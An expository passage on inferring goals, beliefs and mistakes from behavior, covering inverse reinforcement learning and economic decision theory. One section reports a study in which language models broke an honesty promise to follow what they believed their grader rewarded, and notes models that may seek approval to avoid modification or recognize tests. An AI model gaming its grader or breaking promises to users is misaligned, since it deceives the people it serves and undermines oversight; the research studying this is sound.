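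The condition fails, for any number of experts, if part of the state changes independently of the actions and the rest of the state, as the weather does in the gardener's world. A gardener who enjoys sunshine gets the same pleasure from it whatever they do with the tree, so this pleasure never affects their choices. Watching other gardeners in wetter or drier places doesn't help, because they can't affect the weather either.

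Rolland and colleagues give the example of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. They compared two environments with different amounts of random variation, each with 400 states. Only 552 equations were independent, well short of the 799 required. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the same two environments determined all three weights exactly.

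Different experts may have different tastes, which is a risk when using several of them. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one expert in a changing environment instead, but this requires the expert's tastes to stay the same.

### Deadlines

A known deadline can provide the necessary variation within a single environment. Suppose the two-state agent knows it will act only ten times and nothing afterwards matters. With the true reward, it moves from A to B 71 percent of the time until the last step. At the last step, being in B has no future benefit, so the agent chooses at random. An agent with the shaped reward would almost always move from A at the last step, to collect the reward of 9. Observers can therefore infer immediate rewards from behavior at the deadline, then use earlier behavior to infer how much the agent values reaching each state.

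Kuno Kim and colleagues, in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), find exactly when this works if each action has only one possible outcome in each state. As Cao and colleagues restate the condition, identification is possible if the agent can reach every state from the start and can return to the start by loops whose lengths, counted in actions, have no common factor greater than 1. A single action that leaves the agent at the start satisfies the loop condition. The deadline must also be far enough away, and two steps suffice for the two-state agent.

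The condition fails, for example, for a courier who starts at a depot and alternates between the depot and a customer. Every loop has an even length, and over ten steps the courier always spends five at the depot and five with customers. A bonus for being with any customer would add the same total to every route, so it would never affect the courier's choices.

This method requires the reward to stay the same as the deadline approaches. The observer must also know the deadline and any final reward. Rawat and Rust report that when experts have different planning horizons, observers can identify their discount factors as well as their rewards.

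### Experiments the observer designs

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh let the observer choose the environments in which the agent acts. They distinguish ambiguity about the agent's reward that such experiments can remove from ambiguity that no experiment can remove. They assume that the agent always acts optimally and that its reward depends only on the state.

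Suppose such an agent likes the garden best, the cellar least and the kitchen in between. The observer builds an environment in which one action leads permanently to the kitchen, and the other leads permanently to the garden with probability p and to the cellar otherwise. As in the lottery method for measuring utility, the value of p at which the agent switches from one action to the other shows where the kitchen's reward lies between the other two. Each experiment can halve the range of possible switching points, so ten experiments can narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

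No experiment of this kind can reveal the scale of the reward or any constant added to it. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, leaves the best action the same in every environment. For a softmax agent with a known noise scale, only the constant remains unknown.

A cooperative subject does not remove the need to change the environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Nan Jiang and Singh, 2017) discusses a proposal in which a person actively helps a machine learn their reward function. It points out that the reward function remains ambiguous if the two work on only one task, and suggests combining the proposal with multiple tasks.

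### Assumptions in place of variation

When an observer can't change the environment, assumptions about the reward can still narrow down the possible goals. These assumptions are especially important if the reward may change over time, because the observer can then assign every state a new value at every step.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider two such assumptions. One is that the reward rarely changes. Their algorithm works backward from the end of the record and introduces a new reward only when the current one can no longer explain the behavior. They prove that this finds the fewest possible changes.

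One test used an agent that moved around a five-by-five grid for 50 steps while its reward changed five times. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes. It also found all five from 8 million recorded runs, but only 3.5 on average from 1 million and 1.1 from 200,000. With less data, the observer must allow for larger errors in the estimated policy, so a reward that changes fewer times can also fit the observed behavior.

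The other assumption is that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few features, whose weights can change. The observer doesn't need to know the features in advance. In the test, the agent cared to varying degrees about reaching home and reaching water. The fitted rewards predicted its behavior in two altered grids almost as well as the true rewards did, and better than two earlier methods did. But if an agent's reward changed often or involved many features, a simpler reward could also fit its behavior, and the algorithm would then return the simpler one.

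Another kind of assumption is that one option has a known value. In the study of serialized fiction by Lee and colleagues, which Rawat and Rust describe, stopping has a reward of 0 and ends the process. The odds of reading rather than stopping therefore measure the total value of reading, not just its value relative to another unknown.

Suppose readers stop at one episode 10 percent of the time and at the next 20 percent of the time. With a noise scale of 1, reading the first episode has a total value of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Part of this comes from the chance to continue at the next episode, which is worth −log 0.2, or about 1.6, once the reader gets there. With a discount factor of 0.9, that chance contributes about 1.45, which leaves an immediate reward of about 0.75 for reading the first episode.

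Lee and colleagues used estimates like these to predict that charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free would keep people reading and raise revenue. The estimates rely on the assumption that stopping is worth the same in every state. If readers had something better to do in the evening, the estimates would wrongly show that they enjoyed the episodes less then.

### Predictions that every fitting reward shares

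An observer may not need to identify the reward to predict behavior. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues, and by van der Laan and colleagues, showing that some predictions about new situations are the same for every reward that fits the observed behavior.

The formula for potential shaping helps show which predictions these are. Suppose the transitions and discount factor stay the same, and a known bonus is added to the reward for an action. Any two rewards that differed by shaping before the change still differ by the same shaping afterwards, so they predict the same behavior. Multiplying every reward by the same number is also safe, because it only multiplies the potential. Multiplying the rewards for just one action is not safe, because the result depends on their unknown levels. The two-state agent illustrates all three cases:

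| Change | Predicted behavior | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1 for staying in A | Moves from A | 36% | 36% |
| All rewards double | Moves from A | 86% | 86% |
| Only the rewards for moving double | Stays in B | 55% | 86% |

Van der Laan and colleagues found that removing an action is safe too. Observing several environments can also make some changes to the transitions or the discount factor safe.

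Rolland and colleagues show that every reward consistent with the observed experts predicts the same behavior in a new environment if and only if watching another expert there would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further. In one of their tests, an agent moved around a grid while random wind pushed it off course. No number of experts could identify the reward, because the agent could not affect the wind. But four experts under different wind patterns were enough to predict the best behavior under any other pattern. Observations from the two investment environments also led to correct predictions for a third, where productivity varied much more.

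These predictions are reliable only while the uncontrollable part of the state stays outside the agent's control. If the gardener bought a sunlamp, an observer would need to know how much the gardener enjoys sunshine to predict what the gardener would do.

### Scoring rewards instead of choosing one

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, propose scoring each candidate reward by how well it explains the behavior. The score is the highest total any policy could earn under that reward, minus the total the observed policy earns. A score of 0 means the behavior is optimal under that reward, and a higher score means a worse fit.

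In one example, a person chooses a muffin over cake or soup. One candidate goal assigns 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. Another assigns them 0, 1 and 0. A test of exact optimality rejects both, because neither ranks the muffin highest. Scoring each candidate by the gap between the muffin's value and the highest value gives 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second, which reflects how much better the first explains the choice. Afriat's efficiency index serves a similar purpose for shoppers' choices.

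Scores are also easier to estimate than the full set of rewards that fit perfectly. Suppose a gardener tends 1,000 trees with unripe fruit, and the reward can depend only on whether the gardener waits or picks. If the gardener waits at every tree, any reward that favors waiting fits. If the gardener picks at even one tree, only a reward that treats waiting and picking alike fits. An observer who has seen the gardener wait at 999 trees still doesn't know which set is right, but does know that a reward of 1 for waiting and 0 for picking has a score of either 0 or 0.001, averaged over the trees. Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the full set can require observing the expert in every state, even in environments with a simple linear structure. Their scoring algorithm does not require this.

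The scores don't rule out trivial rewards, since a constant reward always scores a perfect 0. They also depend on scale. Dividing the second candidate's numbers by 100 gives 0, 0.01 and 0, which lowers its score from 1 to 0.01 without changing how it ranks the foods. Observers therefore need to put rewards on a common scale before comparing their scores.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

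An experimenter can also change what an agent believes about its situation. This can help distinguish between two motives a language model might have. The model may do what its developers intend, or it may do whatever it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. During training, these motives are observationally equivalent as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

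*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated these motives in models from OpenAI. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another, while in the other copy's documents the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared the styles they used. If each copy tends to use the style it believes the grader prefers, beliefs about the grader are influencing the model's behavior more than beliefs about users.

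The documents had to describe both sides' preferences. In early trials, they described only one side's, and the models guessed the other's from it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favored a certain style, concluded that the leadership would support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might not believe them or might recognize a test. One model wrote that it would side with users because graders would reward that.

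To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete it only by breaking that promise. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed over whether honesty or completing the task mattered more.

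| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader favored completing the task | Broke it when the grader favored honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' average tendency to side with the grader also increased during training, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed relatively little. In a separate test, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted its behavior by an average of 33 percentage points in response to the grader's preferences. A version trained to cheat on its tasks for reward shifted by 86 points.

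These results show that beliefs about the grader affected what the models did, but they don't identify a complete reward function. They apply to the tasks tested and versions of o3 without safety training. A small difference between two copies is hard to interpret because the model might give both sides equal weight, ignore both, or fail to apply what it learned from the documents. Højmark and colleagues found that models often failed to recall the new information in some of the coding environments. The documents can also have side effects. Both copies of the earlier o3 broke the promise less often than before the extra training, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

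The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification. Both would follow the grader while it has power over them. They might behave differently only once the grader could no longer affect that other goal.

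## Can goals be separated from beliefs and mistakes?

Someone who carries an umbrella on a dry morning may expect rain, or may think rain unlikely but hate getting wet. An action depends on what the agent wants, what it believes and how well it chooses. Most methods for inferring rewards assume that the agent's beliefs are true and that its mistakes follow a known formula. If either assumption is wrong, the observer will attribute some behavior to the agent's goal when a false belief or a mistake caused it.

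### Two explanations for the same bets

Suppose an observer offers the seller bets on tomorrow's weather. Each pays x dollars if it rains and y dollars if it stays dry. The seller always takes the bet with the larger value of x + y/2, so $1 if it rains is as good as $2 if it stays dry. Here are two explanations:

- The seller thinks rain has probability 1/2, and money counts double when it rains because nobody comes to the stand. A bet is then worth ½ · 2x + ½ · y = x + y/2.
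- The seller thinks rain has probability 2/3, and money counts the same in any weather. A bet is then worth ⅔ · x + ⅓ · y = ⅔(x + y/2).

The second value is always two thirds of the first, so both explanations rank all bets identically. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general rule. An observer may replace the agent's belief μ with any other belief μ̃ that gives every state a positive probability, as long as the utility in each state s is multiplied by μ(s)/μ̃(s). Probability times utility stays the same, and the bets reveal only this product. For the seller, all of these combinations fit:

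| Probability of rain | Value of a dollar in the rain, relative to a dry day |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 67% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.22 |

The explanations predict different choices once something changes the value of money. After buying insurance that makes up for lost sales on wet days, a seller who thinks rain has probability 1/2 should start valuing $1 in the rain and $1 on a dry day equally. One who thinks rain has probability 2/3 should still want $2 on a dry day for each $1 in the rain.

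Economists call utility *state-dependent* when it varies with the state of the world. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that if a person's preferences among bets meet certain conditions, the person acts as if maximizing expected utility with a single set of probabilities. Those probabilities are unique only if the utility of money is the same in every state. Savage's conditions guarantee that some probabilities and utilities fit the person's preferences, but not that those probabilities are the person's actual beliefs.

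The best-known objection comes from Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987. It concerns a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers several ways the man might react to her death. Suppose he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and he would enjoy money half as much without her. His bets satisfy all of Savage's conditions, yet Savage's method assigns her survival a probability of 2/3, for the same reason as in the seller's case. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, the method implies that he is certain she will survive.

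Some kinds of state-dependence do show up in the bets. If the husband would become more cautious about risk after his wife's death, or would prefer having less money, his bets break Savage's conditions and the observer knows something is wrong. Savage conceded Aumann's point. As Tsakas recounts, he called the difficulty serious but accepted it for lack of a better approach. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* extends Savage's framework to utilities that depend on events. The probabilities are then no longer unique, and Karni and Schmeidler had to give a separate economic reason for selecting one set.

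### Betting on something else

Tsakas proposes asking the person to bet on a proxy, a different event that is connected with the one of interest but has no importance of its own. In his example, a paralyzed man may or may not recover, and his wife would value money more if he did. The man is in a trial that gives him either a new drug or a placebo, with equal chances. His wife knows the chances but not whether he received the drug.

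The observer offers her bets on the treatment that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he does not. Within each group of bets his health is the same whichever treatment he had, so her bets reveal her beliefs. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he had the drug if he recovers, and a 45 percent chance if he does not. If p is her probability of recovery, the overall chance of the drug must come to one half:

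0.6p + 0.45(1 − p) = 0.5

This gives p = 1/3. By Bayes' rule, the probability she assigns to recovery if he had the placebo is 0.4 × ⅓ / 0.5, or about 27 percent, which is what she would have believed without the trial.

The method assumes that, given her husband's eventual health, she does not care which treatment he had. This is much easier to believe than the assumption it replaces, that she does not care whether he recovers, although it would fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects. She must also think the drug makes a difference. Otherwise both of her conditional beliefs would be 50 percent, and every value of p would solve the equation.

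Other economists have tried to learn people's beliefs from what they do to make an event more or less likely. Baccelli (2019) finds that this evidence is not enough in general. In his earlier paper, he argues that any complete solution requires evidence of preferences that go beyond choices, such as preferences between hypothetical situations. The difficulty also depends on the theory of choice. In *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, Mononen shows that choices can identify both beliefs and utilities for many agents who do not maximize expected utility.

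### Known goals and assumed beliefs

An observer who already knows the goal can use the same reasoning to infer beliefs. For example, an observer who knows that a dollar counts double to the seller when it rains can work out that the seller gives rain a probability of 1/2.

Rawat and Rust describe how, in 2025, Anderson and colleagues estimated professional tennis players' beliefs from their serves. They assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, so the direction of each serve depends only on how the server thinks it affects the chance of winning. They still needed to restrict the form of the beliefs, because with n states and k actions there are about n²k transition probabilities to estimate, and a policy provides only n(k − 1) numbers. The method also depends on the assumed reward being correct. If a player were avoiding hard serves to protect a sore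 shoulder, the researchers would wrongly infer that the player doubted those serves worked.

When economists want to infer goals instead, they often assume *rational expectations*, which means that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Suppose the gardener values a ripe fruit at 4 and an unripe one at 1, but wrongly thinks that an unripe fruit has only a 10 percent chance of ripening each week. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gardener should pick the fruit unripe. An observer who knows that the true chance is 50 percent, and assumes the gardener knows it too, will conclude that the gardener values a ripe fruit at most 3.2 times as much as an unripe one. More observations of the same gardener will not correct this error, but changing the gardener's beliefs might. Højmark and colleagues made a similar change to what language models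 believed about their graders.

### When paying attention is costly

People also act on incomplete information because learning more takes time or effort. In theories of *rational inattention*, an agent weighs that time or effort against the benefit of choosing better. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean's 2015 test of this idea requires the observer to know the true state and to record how often the agent takes each action in each state.

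Suppose half the melons at a market are ripe, and a shopper buys 80 percent of the ripe ones and 30 percent of the unripe ones. Of the melons the shopper buys, 73 percent are ripe, compared with 22 percent of those left behind. These figures show how well informed the shopper is when buying a melon and when leaving one behind. An observer who assumed the shopper could always tell ripe melons from unripe ones would conclude that the shopper sometimes wants unripe melons.

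The shopper's choices also limit what the goal can be. Let g be the gain from buying a ripe melon and l the loss from buying an unripe one. Buying must be worthwhile when 73 percent are ripe, so l can be at most about 2.7g. Leaving a melon must be worthwhile when 22 percent are ripe, so l must be at least about 0.29g. If an experimenter set the gain at $1 and the loss at $4, the shopper would do better never to buy, so these choices would refute the theory however much effort attention takes.

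Another condition compares decisions with different stakes. Suppose someone earns $1 for a correct answer in one task and $10 in another that is equally difficult. They are right 90 percent of the time in the $1 task and 60 percent in the $10 task, so they expect to earn $0.90 + $6 = $6.90. Swapping the attention they give to the two tasks would raise this to $0.60 + $9 = $9.60 with the same total effort, so no cost of attention that is the same in both tasks can explain their choices. Caplin and Dean proved that if choices meet both conditions, some cost of attention does explain them, and the data then put bounds on that cost.

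The tests assume that people interpret what they learn correctly. A shopper who wrongly thought nearly all melons were ripe could buy the same melons as a shopper who judged ripeness correctly, but for a different reason.

Rational inattention can also explain softmax behavior, as can hidden bonuses and a taste for variety. Rawat and Rust cite Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, who showed in 2015 that the softmax form follows if agents incur a penalty for information based on how much it reduces their uncertainty, measured by entropy. In the general version of their formula, the agent also favors actions that seemed promising before it gathered information. An observer who uses the plain softmax rule may therefore mistake an expectation for a preference. If inattention is the cause, removing the penalty should make the choices less random.

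### Any behavior with any claim about well-being

An observer can at least check a belief about rain against the weather. Mistaken choices are harder to identify because there is no comparable record of what the person should have chosen.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, show that choices reveal little about well-being even if people never make mistakes. Let h(x|X) be a person's happiness when choosing option x from menu X. For any collection of menus, any choices from them, and any menu Z in the collection, some function h makes every observed choice the best on its menu and makes Z the menu that leaves the person happiest.

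The proof sets h to 1 for the option the person takes from each menu and to 0 for the rest, then adds 10 to every option on Z. The differences within each menu stay the same, so the choices are still optimal, but the person is now happiest with Z. As with the Q-values of a softmax agent, the choices reveal differences within a menu but not the menu's overall level. The proof relies on treating the same option on two menus as two outcomes, the same step that earlier turned a cycle into a ranking.

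Kőszegi and Rabin give the extreme example of a person who always chooses cake over a painful death but would be happiest if death were the only option. Asking the person to choose between menus doesn't reveal this preference. Someone choosing between a death-only menu and one with both options can still avoid death, and this person dislikes being able to avoid it.

In a more realistic case, someone who always shares money when possible may enjoy sharing, or may share out of guilt and be happier without the opportunity. In experiments, most people would rather receive $11 while a stranger gets $25 than have both receive $10. They may not mind getting less than the stranger, or they may mind but feel even worse about making the stranger poorer.

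Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, conclude that any behavior, combined with any claim about which situations are good for a person, is consistent with utility maximization. Economists usually rule out the strange combinations by assuming that the menu itself doesn't affect well-being. Kőszegi and Rabin often find that assumption reasonable, but no one can confirm it from the choices alone. This problem matters to someone who chooses a person's options for them, but not to someone who only wants to predict what the person will take from a given menu.

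### Using a mistake to find a preference

To help separate preferences from mistakes, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose starting with a weak assumption about preferences, such as that people prefer more money to less, and using bets to find out what someone believes. If the beliefs don't match the true probabilities, the observer looks for a theory of preferences and mistakes that explains the person's behavior in as many settings as possible.

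In their example, a woman bets on a fair coin. Each entry in the table gives what she would receive for heads and then for tails:

| Last three flips | Takes | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $85, $120 | $120, $90 |
| Tails | $120, $85 | $90, $120 |
| Heads | 4 apples, 4 oranges | 5 oranges, 5 apples |
| Tails | 4 oranges, 4 apples | 5 apples, 5 oranges |

If she has seen no flips, she makes the opposite choices and takes the larger amounts.

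With a fair coin, a bet that pays $120 or $90 is better than one that pays $120 or $85, whichever side pays the $120. Yet after three heads she takes the $85 bet with the $120 on tails, and after three tails she takes the $85 bet with the $120 on heads. She apparently believes that after a run of one side the other is due, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

After three heads she expects tails and takes the fruit bet that pays oranges on tails, even though it offers less fruit. After three tails she again takes the bet that pays oranges on the side she expects. So she must like oranges more than apples. If she thinks tails has a probability of 2/3 after three heads, and she values fruit in proportion to the amount, an orange must be worth more than two apples to her. An observer who assumed her beliefs were correct would have to conclude that she sometimes prefers less fruit.

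This inference depends on the assumption that money is worth the same to her after heads as after tails. A similar assumption failed for the fruit seller. It is plausible here because few people have anything else at stake in a coin flip. Kőszegi and Rabin note that it is less plausible for investors betting on the stock market, because they need money more when the market falls.

She might instead understand coins perfectly and simply enjoy betting on a change. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that this theory can reproduce all of her choices, and even their own conclusions about what is good for her. They prefer to explain her choices by the gambler's fallacy because that explanation predicts her behavior in other settings, whereas the theory of unusual tastes has to be adjusted after each new observation.

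Bets can also reveal mistaken beliefs about one's own behavior. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine people who will later choose between candy and an apple, and can now attach a one-cent payment to either choice. Someone who attaches it to the apple and then eats the candy has apparently mispredicted their own choice. But if the later choice is uncertain, they might have attached the cent to give themselves an incentive to eat the apple.

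We can know that someone made a mistake without knowing which choice was the mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who expects and intends to give birth without anesthetics, but asks for them during labor. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case her later choice is better for her, or she may have lacked the self-control to do what she really wanted, in which case her earlier choice is better. Both explanations account for her failed prediction, but they imply opposite ways to help her.

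### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without assuming anything about how well the agent chooses. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and limitations. The observer knows the environment and the complete policy π, and looks for pairs (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

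Their first theorem has two parts. First, for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs π. Second, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function leads it to that policy. This follows from the definition of a policy that the planner can produce.

All of these pairs fit the patient gardener, who waits beside unripe fruit and picks ripe fruit:

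| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Looks ahead and follows the best plan | 4 for picking a ripe fruit, 1 for an unripe one |
| Always waits for ripeness, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the gardener does, 0 otherwise |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the gardener does, 0 otherwise |
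| Looks ahead and follows the worst plan | −4 for picking a ripe fruit, −1 for an unripe one |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three pairs degenerate. The last pair reverses the gardener's goal. For any planner p, they define −p as the planner that responds to R as p would respond to −R. If p and R fit the behavior, so do −p and −R, because the two reversals cancel.

An observer who tries to help without knowing which pair is right can do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm by *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one under the true reward. They use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the helper follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose R is the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst totals. A policy's regret under R is its distance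 from the best total, and its regret under the reversed reward, −R, is its distance from the worst total under R. The two regrets add up to the whole gap, which is the largest possible regret, so one of them must be at least half of it.

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help either if the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores rewards can fit any behavior in the new environments too. Two environments were enough to find the two-state agent's reward only because the observer knew that the agent followed the softmax rule.

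#### Why choosing the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often deal with having too many explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest that fit:

1. Take the shortest program that describes any fitting pair.
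2. Add an instruction to run its planner on its reward. The result is the policy.
3. Add a few lines that turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as "ignore the reward and follow this policy" or "give 1 for whatever this policy does and take the action with the highest reward".
4. The resulting program is longer than the original by at most some constant c, so the degenerate pairs are within c of the simplest fitting pair.

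The program for the reversed goal needs only two extra minus signs, one in front of the reward and one in the planner, so we can hardly use simplicity to tell what an agent wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is much more complicated than the degenerate ones. A pair that people would consider reasonable has to specify the size of every human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is irrational, so describing one reasonable pair takes information beyond the behavior itself. Armstrong and Mindermann call this claim a conjecture because nobody has precisely defined a reasonable pair.

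#### What depends on a "reasonable" language

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes a billion symbols. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if the conversions in their proof never add more than c to the length of the shortest program. Step 4 is then true by definition, so the strength of the result depends on how small c is in languages that people would accept. It should be fairly small, since the conversions use only basic operations such as running a function, finding a maximum and changing a sign.

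But even a small c can matter. Under the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability. If c were 20 bits, a degenerate pair could be about a million times less probable than the true one and still count among the simplest. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that an observer who favors simplicity will choose a degenerate pair. That conclusion depends on the conjecture that the true pair is much longer.

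A critic of the conjecture might argue that a goal-based pair could be the simplest of all, but its advantage over a degenerate pair is at most c, even if goals are the best way to compress behavior. "Wants ripe fruit and looks ahead" is much shorter than a list of what the gardener does in a thousand situations, but a program can also use that short description to compute the policy and then print a degenerate pair.

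The result about reversed goals is firmer because it doesn't need the conjecture. Replacing "find the best plan" with "find the worst plan" and changing the signs of the rewards takes almost no extra code.

#### Replies

Other measures of complexity have similar problems. Counting running time seems to penalize the pair whose planner simply takes the action with the highest reward, because that planner has to work out the policy again for each action it considers. But a planner that ignores the reward takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows simple maximization. Requiring the planner and reward to be similarly complex would exclude the degenerate pairs in the table, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that one could combine those pairs into others that meet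 this requirement.

Another reply is to look at how the agent makes its decisions. In one example, a poker player, Alice, stays in a hand. She may want to win money and think she will probably win because of the cards. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and think she will probably lose because he seems confident. Her action is the same in both cases but her reasoning differs, so someone who could read her reasoning might be able to tell which goal she had. They would first have to know what the parts of her reasoning stood for.

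Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people constantly judge what others want and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. For example, if the gardener bites into a green fruit and grimaces, most people will infer that the gardener dislikes it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions*, and suggest that engineers could build a small set of them into a system that infers rewards and let it learn the rest from behavior. Shared assumptions can still be wrong, and people's agreement about human goals is weaker evidence about the goals of agents whose signals have a different origin.

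### Comparing the two results

Both results show that unlimited observation of choices is not enough, but they leave different things undetermined:

| | Kőszegi and Rabin | Armstrong and Mindermann |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer assumes | The person always makes the best choice | The reward depends only on the state and action |
| What may vary freely | How happy each menu makes the person | How well or badly the agent plans |
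| What choices still reveal | The best option on each menu | Nothing about the reward |

Both proofs are simple because each lets a freely chosen part of the explanation compensate for any change in the goal. Both papers conclude that the observer needs an assumption that can't be tested against choices, and suggest that a modest one may be enough.

The apparent disagreement about simplicity arises because Kőszegi and Rabin use it only after assuming that the woman prefers more money and doesn't care how the coin lands. These assumptions exclude a planner that ignores rewards or seeks the worst outcome. Kőszegi and Rabin then use simplicity to choose among the remaining theories, and they choose the gambler's fallacy over a taste for betting on change.

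### How much harm can a slightly wrong model do?

An observer who accepts some assumptions about mistakes will probably still get the details wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far behavior can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

Some errors are harmless. If a softmax agent's choices are twice as noisy as the observer thinks, the observer will infer rewards half as large as the true ones, and these rank all policies correctly. An error in the discount factor can be much worse. Suppose the true value is 0.89, the observer uses 0.90, and the observer knows the value of every state. An observer who calculates rewards from the soft Bellman equation will then understate each one by 0.01 times the expected value of the next state. If one action leads to a state worth 1,000 more than the state a second action leads to, in units of the noise, the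 observer will understate the first action's reward by 10 more than the second's. That could easily reverse the order of the two rewards.

Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved in 2022 that a small bias in behavior can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Suppose the gardener nearly always picks a ripe fruit, leaves it once in 1,000 decisions, and would choose to break the branch once in a million. But the gardener is clumsy and breaks the branch by accident twice in 1,000 decisions. An observer using the softmax rule will conclude that breaking the branch is better for the gardener than leaving the fruit by log 2, or about 0.7, when in fact it is worse by about 6.9. Accidents affect only two decisions in 1,000, but they make breaking the branch about 2,000 times as frequent, and the softmax rule infers differences in reward from the logarithms of frequencies.

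Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also found conditions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of behavior. Under these conditions, improving the model reliably improves the inferred reward. The conditions have to exclude cases like the clumsy gardener, where a tiny change in behavior looks like a large change in the goal.

### Keeping only the unambiguous choices

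Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to avoid modeling mistakes. They separate the objects a person chooses from the conditions of the choice, such as the order in which a cafeteria displays its food. They count object A as unambiguously better than object B if the person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the conditions. These comparisons can't form a cycle, because if A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, a person offered all three could not choose any of them.

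However, this method leaves many questions unanswered. In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it for. The median was $7.12. Other students, who could choose between a mug and money, valued it at a median of $3.12. If one person gave both valuations, the method would rank the mug as unambiguously better than any amount below $3.12 and worse than any amount above $7.12. It would give no ranking for amounts in between, and observing the person in more conditions could widen this range but never narrow it.

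Bernheim and Rangel suggest narrowing it by discarding choices made when something impaired the person's attention or ability to process information. But this again requires judging which choices are mistakes, and it can discard useful evidence. If an observer ignored everything the woman chose after a run of heads or tails, the remaining choices would show only that she prefers five fruits to four, because her preference for oranges appears only in the choices that the gambler's fallacy distorted.

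The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the term *preference purification* for attempts to work out what people would have chosen without their mistakes. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues, for example, considered a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about risky treatments were inconsistent. They proposed fitting a psychological model to the answers, removing the parts that represent bias, and using the rest to choose the treatment.

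Purifying preferences by removing the effects of mistakes assumes that what remains is consistent. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front. Even with perfect memory, complete information, great intelligence and unlimited self-control, the customer might still feel like eating different things depending on where the food is, and this need not involve any error in reasoning. Similarly, already owning a mug seems a poor reason for students to value it at twice as much, but that doesn't show whether the owners' $7.12 is too high or the non-owners' $3.12 is too low. Purification is easier to justify when something outside the person's preferences sets the standard, such as the true odds of a coin or the price of identical electricity from two suppliers.

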